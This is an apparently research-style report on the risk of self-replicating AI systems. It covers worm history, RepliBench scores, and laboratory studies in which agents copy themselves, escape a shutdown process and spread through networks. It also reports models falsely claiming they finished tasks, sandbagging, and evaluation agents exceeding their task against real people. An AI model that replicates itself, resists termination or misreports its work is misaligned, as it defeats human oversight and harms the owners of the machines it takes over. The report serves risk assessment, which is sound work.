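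Errata Security also tested the two explanations. Each copy of Witty carried scraps of leftover memory from the machine that sent it, which made it possible to reconstruct which machine had infected which. A hundred preselected victims should have produced about a hundred separate lines of descent, but Errata Security found only two. It concedes that a cunning author could have forged the traces, and it lacked the data on the Army's devices needed to rule this out. Even so, forgery seems much less likely than luck.

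Witty's timing is still a sign of planning despite this criticism. The worm appeared the day after the manufacturer announced the flaw, whereas earlier worms had come weeks after the flaws they used became public. That suggests either very fast work or advance knowledge. But Witty also overwrote random parts of its victims' disks until the machines crashed, and half of the infected machines were inactive within twelve hours. Nobody who wanted lasting copies would have built it that way, so Witty is evidence of little besides speed.

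The evidence of planning is much firmer for Stuxnet, which sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian nuclear plant. Its payload acted only when it found the kind of industrial control system used there. Halstead and Righetti collected estimates of $1–2 billion for the whole operation, which included building mock centrifuges, testing the malware on them and gathering intelligence through human sources. Estimates for the malware itself run from $3 million to $20 million. By these estimates, the code accounted for at most about 2% of the cost, so the price of software alone can greatly understate a builder's effort. Stuxnet still spread well beyond its target. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010, a few months after researchers discovered the worm.

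Russian state hackers began work on NotPetya in December 2016 and released it in June 2017. Experts cited by Halstead and Righetti consider it sophisticated and well tested, unlike WannaCry. It entered organisations through accounting software that most Ukrainian firms used, then spread inside their networks and made their data unrecoverable. The designers apparently meant to confine the damage to Ukraine, but the worm spread abroad through international companies, such as the shipping firm Maersk, whose Ukrainian offices were connected to their networks elsewhere. It also hit many companies in Russia.

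Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at around $10 billion and think a substantial part of it may have been accidental. They rely mainly on an academic study that found $1.8 billion in direct losses at eight firms outside Ukraine and $7.3 billion in lost revenue among businesses that depended on them. The number of infections is less certain because it comes from one anonymous expert's impression of the clean-up.

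| Worm | Computers infected | Time taken | Damage | Main error or sign of planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | About 6,000 | Hours | Machines overloaded | Reinfected machines too often |
| Code Red (second version), 2001 | More than 359,000 | Under 14 hours | Over $2.6 billion, including later strains | Corrected the first version's fault |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 | About 15 minutes | Heavy network traffic | Bugs that did not slow it |
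| Witty, 2004 | At most 12,000 | About 45 minutes | Corrupted disks | Release one day after the flaw became public |
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | About 100,000 | Many months | Centrifuges at one plant | Tests on mock equipment |
| WannaCry, 2017 | About 230,000 | About 7 hours | $1–4 billion | Accidental off switch, faulty payment system |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About 670,000 | Hours | About $10 billion | Well tested, but spread beyond its target |

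The two best-prepared worms in the table both spread further than their builders wanted. Builders can test whether copies work, but testing is much less useful for predicting where the copies will end up. A capable builder is therefore more likely than a careless one to produce something that works, but may be only slightly more likely to keep control of it.

### Worms that nobody had written

More than twenty years ago, after the Code Red outbreak, Staniford and colleagues asked how much worse a worm could be if a skilled author used methods that no known author had yet tried. They fitted a simple growth model to traffic measured during the outbreak, checked that a simulated worm followed the same curve, and then improved the simulated worm.

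In a simulated population of 300,000 vulnerable machines, a faster worm infected nearly all of them in less than an hour. When its author had also prepared the attack before release, it took about 15 minutes. The researchers calculated that an author who had surveyed almost every likely target beforehand could infect most of them in under thirty seconds, too fast for people to respond. They also argued that a slow worm hiding among ordinary traffic could eventually infect 10 million computers.

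They had no evidence that such an author existed. They argued for assuming one because the improvements required patience and some organisation but no new discovery. The preparation took few resources and was unlikely to attract attention, and even its most demanding part was easily within a state's means. They also thought that control of a million computers could matter in a war. The next year, in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, Weaver, Paxson and colleagues considered the builder more directly. They argued that understanding the threat requires knowing who might use a worm and what it might carry, as well as how it spreads.

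In their 2004 paper "A Worst-Case Worm", Weaver and Paxson estimated that a worm aimed at widely used Windows services, with a highly destructive payload, could do $50 billion or more in direct damage. They combined a simple cost model with their own understanding of what an attack could accomplish, and called the result an approximation at best. They wanted a figure that could guide spending on defence. Past worms were a poor basis for that figure, because a defence budget based on them would account only for attackers who had already released worms.

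One objection to this sort of reasoning is that it has no stopping point, since anyone can imagine a slightly better attacker. Staniford and colleagues partly avoided this problem by starting from a measured outbreak and changing one thing at a time, so that a critic could reject one step without rejecting the whole argument.

Later events supported some of the projections. Within a year, Slammer spread faster than people could respond. Witty then did so with only a small number of scattered victims, which researchers had long predicted was possible and which Shannon and Moore call the first demonstration. Conficker reached about 10 million computers in 2008, though by more noticeable means than the slow worm projected in 2002. No known worm has come close to the projected spread time of thirty seconds.

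No worm has come close to Weaver and Paxson's damage estimate either. Their $50 billion in 2004 dollars is roughly $85 billion today, about eight times the estimate for NotPetya, which was probably the most expensive cyberattack in history. Either Weaver and Paxson were too pessimistic, or nobody with the ability has tried. Halstead and Righetti lend some support to the second explanation by estimating that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms could have done around $100 billion of damage at the time.

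Halstead and Righetti reached that figure after rejecting several higher ones. One was $3.9 trillion, which assumes a constant cost per computer and a WannaCry that kept doubling every 1.2 hours, with no off switch and no patched machines. It would then have reached all of the roughly 400 million vulnerable computers after another 13 hours. They rejected this estimate because infections slow down as uninfected machines become scarce, people disconnect their computers, and a company that has already stopped work loses little more when the rest of its machines fail. They give more weight to 2019 scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's, in which 30 to 73 million computers are infected at a cost of $85–193 billion. For a worm released today they use a range of $10–150 billion, because defences have improved.

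The similarity between the 2004 and 2026 figures is weak confirmation, since both rest on an imagined number of victims and an assumed cost for each. The cost per computer implied by Lloyd's is about $2,600, while the one that Halstead and Righetti derive from NotPetya is about $17,000. The worst-case literature does show that several of the errors and choices that limited past worms were easy to avoid, so the damage those worms did is not an upper limit.

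### The builders who are missing from the record

Halstead and Righetti draw on a dataset of 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023, compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. Thirteen of them appeared before 2005, and many of those were probably the work of individuals with modest skills. The four later ones came from criminal groups and states. Better defences explain much of the change. Microsoft introduced email filtering and regular security updates in 2003, and when it later turned automatic updates on by default in Windows XP, the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%. (Worms have not died out. In September 2025 one called Shai-Hulud spread through hundreds of packages on npm, a public library of program code.)

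The dataset includes a worm only if it hit a significant number of companies and some public source claimed it caused more than $800 million in damage. This excludes quiet worms. Halstead and Righetti leave out Stuxnet, the most thoroughly planned worm discussed here, because they do not think its economic damage was large enough. Witty is also absent. The dataset is a reasonable guide to expensive outbreaks, but it omits many skilled builders, which limits its use for judging what such builders can do.

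An exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw, can stay secret for years. The US National Security Agency (NSA) spent nearly a year developing one called EternalBlue, then used it secretly for at least five years. Outsiders learned of it only because a group called the Shadow Brokers stole it and published it in April 2017. The WannaCry worm used it within a month, and the NotPetya worm within eleven weeks. Without the theft, the public record would not include EternalBlue, and it probably would not include either worm.

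Anyone could download the exploit after the leak, but the two destructive worms that followed both came from states. An unknown author released a third worm, EternalRocks, which used seven of the stolen tools but had no destructive payload, and withdrew it within weeks when journalists took notice. Halstead and Righetti believe that plenty of individual hackers would have been willing to cause the sort of damage the destructive worms did. The most willing people apparently lacked the skill to build such a worm before most systems had received the update that fixed the flaw. AI might remove that obstacle, which would help them more than a capable builder, who never faced it.

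All of this suggests that the record of past worms understates what skilled people can do. It can also overstate how likely they are to release a worm, because it includes only those who did. Quite a few groups seem to have been able to release one and decided against it.

States and criminals have good reasons not to release worms. A state that releases a destructive worm risks hitting its own companies and allies. It also gives up an exploit it could have used for years of espionage, which other governments largely tolerate. Criminals attract more police attention as the number of victims grows. The gang that built Conficker found that it had spread too far to use safely. Russia rarely prosecutes its hackers, but it arrested members of the DarkSide group after their attack on an American fuel pipeline caused a diplomatic incident.

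Targeted theft also pays much better than WannaCry did. North Korean hackers took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in one operation and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange in another. The exchange theft brought in as much as 6,000 times what WannaCry did.

From this history, Halstead and Righetti roughly estimate a 2–5% chance that, in a given year, at least one well-organised criminal or terrorist group would be willing to launch a data-destroying worm if it could. Their range for the most capable states is 1–5%. They have low confidence in both estimates. The estimate for states is based mainly on a single case in 26 years, NotPetya, which gives a rate of about 4% a year. But one event in 26 years is statistically compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 21% a year, before allowing for undiscovered worms.

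These low estimates also apply only to destructive worms, not to replicators in general. Most of the reasons for restraint are about avoiding attention and indiscriminate damage, and a replicator does not have to cause either. An intelligence agency that used one to keep a foothold in a few networks would face much less diplomatic trouble and might see it as ordinary espionage. The history of mass worms provides almost no evidence about how many capable groups would want to do that.

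### AI in real attacks

Even in the largely automated operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people chose the targets and, by Anthropic's account, stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims. A replicator would have nobody to check them, and a copy that mistakes a failure for a success may stop.

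Anthropic could describe the operation in such detail because it took place on its own service. Companies that host models can see what their customers do, and they publish some of it, but nobody has a comparable view of a group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines. The old sampling problem therefore recurs in public reports of AI misuse, which will over-represent attackers who were willing to work where a provider could see them and are unlikely to include the most careful builders.

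In the same month, Google reported several pieces of malware that used a language model while running. One, PROMPTFLUX, asked Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code and tried to copy itself to removable and shared drives. Google judged that the malware's developers were still testing it and that it could not yet break into a network. Of the publicly known malware outside a laboratory, PROMPTFLUX most resembles a scaffold-only replicator, though not very closely, because the model supplied new code but did not decide where or how to spread.

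AI has since become much better at developing exploits powerful enough to spread without any action by the victim, the step that Halstead and Righetti consider the main obstacle to destructive worms. When they surveyed experts between July 2025 and January 2026, the leading models were good at finding flaws but poor at writing code to exploit them. That changed in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Halstead and Righetti have not studied it in depth, but they find it hard to rule out that an equally capable, freely downloadable model without safeguards would let many moderately skilled hackers develop such exploits.

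Real attacks also show hints of change, although these are hard to interpret. In a preliminary analysis of a Google database, Halstead and Righetti found about four exploits of this very powerful kind in use between 2020 and 2024, and about five in 2025 alone. They used an AI model for the analysis, which nobody outside has checked. The developers they could identify were the United States and its allies, companies that sell spyware to governments, and one prize-winning independent researcher. The count does not show that AI caused the rise.

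As of early December 2026, no AI-driven replicator has been publicly confirmed to have spread outside a laboratory. The AI agents that broke into real organisations during the year did not copy themselves to new machines. A population that doubled every few days and took over large numbers of GPUs would be difficult to hide for long, so the absence of news reports is fairly good evidence that none exists. It is weaker evidence against a few dozen copies controlled by an intelligence agency, since the NSA kept EternalBlue secret for five years.

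Evidence that anyone intends to build a replicator comes mostly from hobbyists, such as the enthusiast Vitalik Buterin failed to dissuade. They are easy to find partly because they talk openly about their plans. History suggests there are more of them. Halstead and Righetti attribute four to nine destructive worms from 1998 to 2005 to individuals with limited skills, and their survey suggests there are about a million hobbyist hackers today. If one in 100,000 of them wanted to release a replicator, that would be ten people.

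The evidence about capable groups is indirect. Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya show that states will release self-spreading software when it serves their aims. No public evidence shows that such a group is building an AI replicator now, but if one were, the first public sign might well be a leak or a mistake, as it was with EternalBlue.

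## Tests of the separate skills replication needs

No AI replicator has been confirmed outside a laboratory, so most of the direct evidence about what one could do comes from tests. Component tests, which measure one skill at a time, are fairly safe because no copy has to spread, and they show which steps are hardest for models. But researchers designed most of these tests with escaped models in mind, so the scores need some adjustment before they are applied to a system backed by a skilled team.

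### RepliBench

The most thorough set of component tests is *RepliBench*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published in April 2025. AISI adapted fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to trace a failure back to its causes. It started with an AI agent copying itself across the internet and worked backwards through what that would require until it reached skills small enough to test. The benchmark has 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families across four domains. Wherever possible, the tasks use simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers (companies that rent out computers).

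| Domain | Example of a task | Results in April 2025 | What a capable builder can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights out of a protected server | Success against simple security, failure against more realistic defences | Everything, by choosing an open-weight model |
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud provider, or pass an identity check | Strong on providers' websites and cryptocurrency payments, complete failure on the identity check | Accounts and money for the first machines |
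| Replicating onto new machines | Set up a copy that can then do the same | Weak | Tested software, though every copy has to repeat the step |
| Persistence | Coordinate a network of machines to a fixed specification | Weak | A sound design, though the copies have to carry it out |

Black, Stickland and colleagues (2025) concluded in *RepliBench* that the five frontier models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the benchmark's 20 task families, but on only nine when the researchers counted just the hardest version of each.

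The measure is pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 7% of them will score about 50%. Allowing ten attempts is generous for an escaped model, but not for a builder in a laboratory.

Some failures had little to do with ability. AISI saw some models claim to have finished a task when they had done nothing, and others refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. Models also skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious, or stopped early despite instructions not to. In 2023, METR had dealt with refusals by editing them into agreement. A capable builder can choose a model without these behaviors or train them away, so the RepliBench scores probably understate what such a builder could get the same models to do.

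As with METR's tasks, failure is more informative than success. AISI argues that a model that cannot do all of the tasks probably cannot replicate by itself, and a developer could use that result in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release). But this holds only if the model has no help. Black and colleagues acknowledge that the ability could soon emerge if models improve in their weak areas "or with human assistance". For example, every model failed the identity check, which AISI took as a serious barrier to ordinary banking for an AI system without human helpers, but members of a criminal group could open bank accounts for it.

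### Scores since April 2025

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives later results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on them, and by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60%. The original paper counted the families in which a model scored above a threshold, so the two sets of figures cannot be combined into one trend, but the improvement is large by either measure.

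In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were good at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but still struggled to set up copies on new machines and to keep access to those machines. Every copy has to repeat these later stages, so a builder cannot complete them in advance but can make them easier. The models did badly at setting up a lasting deployment from scratch, whereas a deliberately built replicator could carry software that people had already tested on many kinds of machine.

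A builder needs an open-weight model to avoid a provider's supervision. AISI also cites outside estimates that these models were four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones in late 2025. If replication skill follows general ability, then by about spring 2026 open-weight models had reached the level the best proprietary models had in summer 2025.

AISI does not appear to have published RepliBench scores for any later period, and the other evidence from the past year or so is indirect. In November 2025 METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed a low risk of rogue replication, citing the model's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes half the time. The best estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. That judgement is now a year old, and it concerned an agent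 working by itself. A builder can divide the work into pieces, and the model's time horizon would then have to cover only the longest piece that each copy must do alone.

In spring 2026 AISI reported that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, was the second to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulated cyberattacks. This did not test replication, but it suggests that models were getting better at combining skills that earlier tests had measured one at a time.

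### The Fudan experiments

Two earlier studies from Fudan University in Shanghai seemed to show more than RepliBench did, because their AI systems produced whole working copies of themselves. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested agents built on two open-weight models. The agent built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B created a separate running copy in 50% of trials, and the one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so in 90%. OpenAI and Google had recently given their own stronger models the lowest risk rating for self-replication.

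The March 2025 follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, covered 32 systems with ten trials each, and 11 of the systems copied themselves at least once. The two best succeeded in seven trials out of ten. Some successful models were small enough to run on a good personal computer. Success rates correlated with the models' general ability at about 0.69. The researchers chose open-weight models because an agent cannot copy a hosted one.

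With only ten trials per system, the count of 11 is approximate. A system that succeeds one time in five on average has about an 11% chance of failing all ten, so a few of the 21 apparent failures may be due to chance.

The more serious criticism is that the task was simple and the systems had a lot of help. The researchers supplied login details, scripts for launching the model and a target with a suitable GPU. The target was an undefended, isolated section of the same physical server, set up to behave like a separate machine. The system had to copy its files there, install some software that the researchers had deliberately left off a list, and start two programs. Language models could already do most of this in 2024. The Fudan researchers reply that the companies' own tests had failed to bring out what models could do, and they published their scaffold so that others could check. They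 also recorded successes on targets with restricted networks or too little storage.

Only some of this help is realistic for a deliberate builder. The builder will give the system working launch scripts, so a test that withheld them would be harder than it needs to be. The builder can also rent the first empty machines with powerful GPUs and supply the login details, but the system has to find the rest by itself. The Fudan experiments are therefore good evidence that open-weight models could do the middle of the process, moving the files and starting the copy, by 2024. They did not test whether a model could get into machines that belong to someone else, which researchers added to such experiments only later.

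These simple tests can be hard to interpret, as a smaller benchmark shows. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on five small tasks, such as copying a program to a neighbouring machine. The models passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model, passed all five tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5 passed two. A lack of general ability can hardly explain GPT-5's result. Some of the failures may have been refusals, but the published scores do not distinguish refusal from inability.

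### Replication under threat of termination

Most of these tests record only whether a copy appears. Zhang, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025) argue in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* that this is a poor guide to risk. They gave 21 models routine jobs on a cluster (a group of computers managed together) and did not tell them to replicate. One job was to keep an online service fast as demand changed. Qwen2.5 72B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both launched additional copies in every trial of this job, but only Qwen launched more than the job required, and it did so every time. The researchers worry that such excess copying is a sign that a system may slip out of control. It also matters to someone deliberately building a self-replicating system, because needless copies use up hardware and attract attention.

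The laboratory added a harsher test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). An automated process kept shutting down copies of the agent's service, and the agent had to keep the service available. Launching more copies in the same place helped only briefly, because the process removed those too. To succeed, the agent had to infer that it needed a separate installation outside the process's control.

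Eighteen of the 21 model variants launched at least one copy in this test, but only seven ever escaped to a separate installation. Averaged across variants, agents launched a copy in 62% of trials and escaped in 12%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, escaping in 70% of its trials.

The failures followed a few patterns. Qwen2.5 72B, which launched copies in 80% of trials and never escaped, kept requesting more copies in the doomed installation while its own checks showed the number falling. Another agent created a suitable replacement, then tried to create it again without checking whether the first attempt had worked. In a third case, the agent mistook the original installation's decline for a sign that it still had work to do and built another replacement. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the most surplus copies of any model and escaped in only 20% of trials.

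The models in this test date from 2024 to mid-2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The 12% also describes systems that nobody had tried to improve, and a capable builder would notice and correct faults like these in a laboratory. But the test was very easy in another way. The agents had permission to create new installations on the cluster, and the process that threatened them followed a fixed rule. It never searched for copies elsewhere, which people cleaning up a network would do.

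### Putting the steps together

As Air and colleagues point out, RepliBench scored its tasks separately and never ran them as a single process. Any estimate of the chance of a complete copy based on those separate scores depends heavily on who does which step.

Suppose that replication has five steps and that a model succeeds at each one 60% of the time. If it works unaided and gets one attempt at each step, it completes all five 0.6^5 of the time, or about 8%. Now suppose that a builder completes two of the steps beforehand, and that the same model, no more skilled than before, can try each of the other three up to three times. It fails a step only when all three attempts fail, which happens 0.4^3 of the time, or 6.4%. It therefore completes each step 93.6% of the time, and all three 0.936^3 of the time, or about 82%.

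| | One attempt per step | Up to three attempts per step |
|---|---|---|
| The system does all five steps | 8% | 72% |
| The builder does two, the system does three | 22% | 82% |

In this example, repeated attempts make more difference than the builder's own work. If both steps that the builder thought could be done once turn out to recur on every new machine, the system has to do all five steps, and the figure in the table falls from 82% to 72%.

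All these figures depend on the assumption that the result of one step or attempt does not change the odds of another. This is doubtful for repeated attempts, because a model that fails once may well fail again for the same reason. The Qwen model did so in the termination test. The Shanghai researchers saw something similar in a separate set of hacking exercises, where agents often succeeded on the first try but rarely recovered from an error.

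Suppose instead that, at each step in the example, the system always fails on one machine in five, however often it tries, and succeeds in 75% of attempts on the others. The average success rate for a first attempt is still 60%, but allowing three attempts raises the success rate of a step to only 79%. The chance that all three steps succeed is then about 49%, compared with 82% in the original example. If every failure were permanent, the extra attempts would add nothing and the chance would be 22%.

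Dependence between steps can raise or lower the chance of a complete copy. It can raise the chance because some machines may be easy at every step and others hard at every step. In the extreme case, the steps all succeed or all fail together, and the unaided system would make a copy 60% of the time instead of 8%. But researchers prepare a clean starting point for each step in a component test, while in a real chain each step inherits the faults of the one before. If an agent records a failed step as complete, as Claude sometimes did in the operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the next step starts without what it needs. A failed attempt may also alert a defender, which makes every later step less likely to succeed.

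### Errors in both directions

Component tests underestimate what a capable builder's system could do when they count failures that the builder could fix. The clearest examples are failing to steal weights or pass identity checks. Results also depend on the quality of the scaffold. On a standard software engineering test, AISI found that the best external scaffolds raised average success rates by almost 40% over a basic one in late 2024, although the gap seemed to be closing by the end of 2025. AISI says it may generally underestimate models' maximum capabilities, and the Shanghai researchers say that determined attackers might get more out of the models than they did.

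A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to, but found no sign of them doing so unprompted in more than 2,700 records of its own tests. Its monitoring could have missed subtle cases. Sandbagging would mislead outside testers more than a builder, who can keep training the model until its performance improves.

The same tests overestimate ability where the real task includes people trying to stop the replicator. RepliBench tasks are simplified versions of real actions, and a replicator would have to complete several such actions in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate in reality.

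More realistic tests would help but carry their own risks. During an AISI cyber evaluation in 2026, agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI had given them this access so they would have the tools a real attacker has. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident, then tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. These precautions are sensible, but they may make some tests less like the conditions a replicator would meet. Builders who do not care about harming bystanders can test under conditions that a government institute cannot responsibly allow.

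A capable builder can do one-time tasks for the system, such as opening an account, so a low score on those tasks is no reason to discount the threat from such a builder. Low scores on setting up and maintaining copies are better evidence of an obstacle. But low scores go out of date quickly, and the latest published ones are more than a year old.

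## Laboratory experiments with AI worms on computer networks

In 2026 two research groups tested the whole process of replication, from breaking into a machine to starting a working copy there. Palisade Research published its results in May, and a group led from the University of Toronto followed in June. Both groups deliberately built their systems to replicate, so their experiments are the closest public evidence of what a capable builder could do. But both groups chose easy targets and did part of the work for the AI.

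### Palisade's planted flaws

Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments at Palisade. In each, an agent on one machine had to take over a second machine and get a language model running on it. The second machine hosted a small web application written for the experiments, with one common type of flaw and no defences. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack and what to install there, but not what the flaw was. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

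The open-weight models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models are hosted, so they installed the largest of these Qwen models instead. The best-known result, 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, therefore measures how often a strong model installed a weaker one.

| Model | What it installed | Refused the task | Took control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
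| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 4% | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 0% | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 62% | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 19% | 58% | 33% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 56% | 94% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 100% | 6% |
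| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 14% | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 10% | 97% | 81% |

The last two columns leave out runs that the model refused. The samples are small. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 65% to 90%. Qwen3.6-27B did better than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B, but with fewer than 50 runs each, the difference could be due to chance.

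All six Claude and GPT models took control of the target in more than 90% of runs, including the two that never produced a working copy. Success rates rose from 6% to 81% within Anthropic's Opus series and from 0% to 33% within OpenAI's GPT-5 series, almost entirely because of improvement at the later steps of moving the model and getting it to run. Those steps were also the weak points in the component tests of 2025. Air and colleagues report that late failures usually came from overlong sessions or stalled file transfers, not from a lack of ability. A capable builder would find and fix such ordinary engineering faults before release.

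Refusal rates varied widely between targets. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of its runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% against the third. Air and colleagues attribute the 78% to the third target's name. Counting refusals as failures lowers the success rate from 33% to 15% for GPT-5.4 and from 19% to 7% for Qwen3.5-122B. These lower rates better indicate what a careless person would get from a model as downloaded. A capable builder can train an open-weight model to stop refusing, so the higher rates are a better guide to what such a builder could achieve.

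### From one copy to a chain

To test whether copies could make further copies, the researchers saved a machine on which an agent had installed a working copy of Qwen3.5-122B, then started that copy against a new target. They did this twice in succession. The success rate was 19% for the original, 9% for its copy and 6% for the copy's copy. The later copies were better at breaking in, taking control in 94% and 96% of runs, but they more often failed to install the next copy. Each step used a different target, so the decline does not show that copies get worse.

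Even a low success rate can sustain growth. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and a copy makes *n* attempts before somebody removes it, it produces *pn* new copies on average. The population grows if *pn* is greater than one. At a 6% success rate, a copy needs 17 attempts. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts would take at most 17 hours if failed attempts take no longer than successful ones. At a 33% success rate, a copy needs four attempts, which would take at most four hours. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion.

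In this simple model, the supply of targets matters more than the success rate. Every attempt requires another reachable machine with an exploitable flaw and a GPU that can run the AI model. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

Palisade's public simulator omits this bottleneck. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours in the simulator, which assumes unlimited targets. That roughly matches sixteen 45-minute rounds in which each copy succeeds 81% of the time, since 1.81^16 is about 13,000. But in the real experiment, Opus installed copies of Qwen models. If each copy succeeded only 19% of the time, as Qwen3.5-122B did, the same sixteen rounds would end with about 16 copies, or about 100 at Qwen3.6-27B's 33%. Palisade's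 researchers describe the simulation as an upper limit.

They also tested a chain of self-replication across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. After they gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine, the model and its copies took over the other three in turn, using a different flaw each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy still worked. They had supplied each target with a GPU and a planted flaw, and had set up each machine so that the next target was easy to find.

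A single chain is too little data to estimate a success rate. If each step worked a third of the time, three in a row would work about 4% of the time. But a builder could afford many failures, because renting the four machines for that long would cost less than $30 at the prices Air and colleagues quote. Stopping such a chain could cost far more, because the copies would be in four countries with different laws and authorities.

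### The Toronto worm

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, studied how an AI worm spreads through a whole network. The researchers come from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines to resemble a company's mix of Linux servers, Windows machines and smart devices. Each machine had at least one flaw or careless setting of a kind that real attackers exploit. The worm started on one machine with no information about the others and had seven days to spread. The researchers repeated the experiment 15 times.

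The worm used an open-weight model from 2025, which the researchers do not name and did not retrain. The model fits on a single data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. On average, the worm identified the flaw on 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, gained full control of 23.1 and started a copy on 20.4 (62%). Those copies made further copies, for about five generations on average and seven at most. The researchers also report that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure appears to be a share of the 31.3 machines whose flaws the worm had identified, and The Hacker News (2026) describes it as a share of the machines that the worm actively targeted.

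The worm took about five days to reach half of the network. The Slammer worm of 2003 reached most of its victims within minutes, but it only had to send the same short piece of code to every machine. The AI worm had to send hundreds of requests to its model for each target. Guan and colleagues point out that the slower spread gives defenders more time to respond, though they expect this advantage to shrink as models and hardware get faster.

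The number of infected machines rose roughly linearly at first, then levelled off as the easy targets ran out. One likely reason growth was not exponential is that all the copies in a run shared a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so extra copies could not do proportionally more work. A replicator that gained computing power as it spread might accelerate, so threat models cannot take a doubling time for larger networks from this experiment.

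The worm gained full control in only 44% of its attempts, but it reached most of the network because other copies returned to machines where earlier attacks had failed. In about two-thirds of the failures, it had identified the right flaw and chosen a suitable approach but made a mistake in carrying it out. Guan and colleagues conclude that the model's main weakness was precision rather than strategy, and they expect better models to make fewer such mistakes. Open-weight models have improved since 2025, so repeating the experiment with a current one would probably produce higher success rates.

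Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The researchers gave the worm published information about these flaws, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. WannaCry carried a single exploit, so installing one update protected a computer against it. A worm that can use new public information is harder to stop with updates, because defenders have to fix each new flaw before the worm exploits it.

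### Stolen computing power

Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU. The Toronto group designed the worm to install its model on such machines, while copies elsewhere would send their requests to that model. The worm is therefore a hybrid of the two designs described earlier, a weight-carrying replicator on a few machines and a scaffold-only replicator on the rest. Its scaffold-only copies, however, call a model on another infected machine instead of one that a company hosts. In principle, such a worm can spread to a cheap camera without relying on any company for access to a model.

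Guan and colleagues draw two conclusions from this design. First, each further infection costs the attacker nothing, because the victims pay for the hardware and electricity. Second, AI developers' safeguards, such as refusing suspicious requests or limiting a customer's use, are irrelevant because the worm does not use the developers' services. To make this second point clearly, the researchers did not let the worm use any access to commercial AI services that it might find on infected machines, a restriction a criminal would have no reason to impose.

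The conclusion about safeguards is sound, as it would be for any replicator that runs an open-weight model itself. The economic argument is right about the attacker's bills after release, but it leaves out the work of designing the worm and the risk of detection, since each infection gives defenders another chance to notice it. For a group that wants to stay hidden, being discovered could be worse than paying to rent a GPU.

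In the main experiment, the worm's model ran on a shared pool of GPUs outside the simulated networks, because the researchers had 30 GPUs and wanted to run 15 networks at once. When the worm reached one of the five GPU machines, it started additional copies there, but those copies also used the pool. The experiment therefore did not test whether the worm could sustain itself on stolen computing power. The setup resembles an outbreak that has already captured a few GPUs elsewhere. Guan and colleagues argue that it did not exaggerate how far the worm spread, because the worm could always fall back on a model that was already running, but they concede that it may have exaggerated how fast the worm spread.

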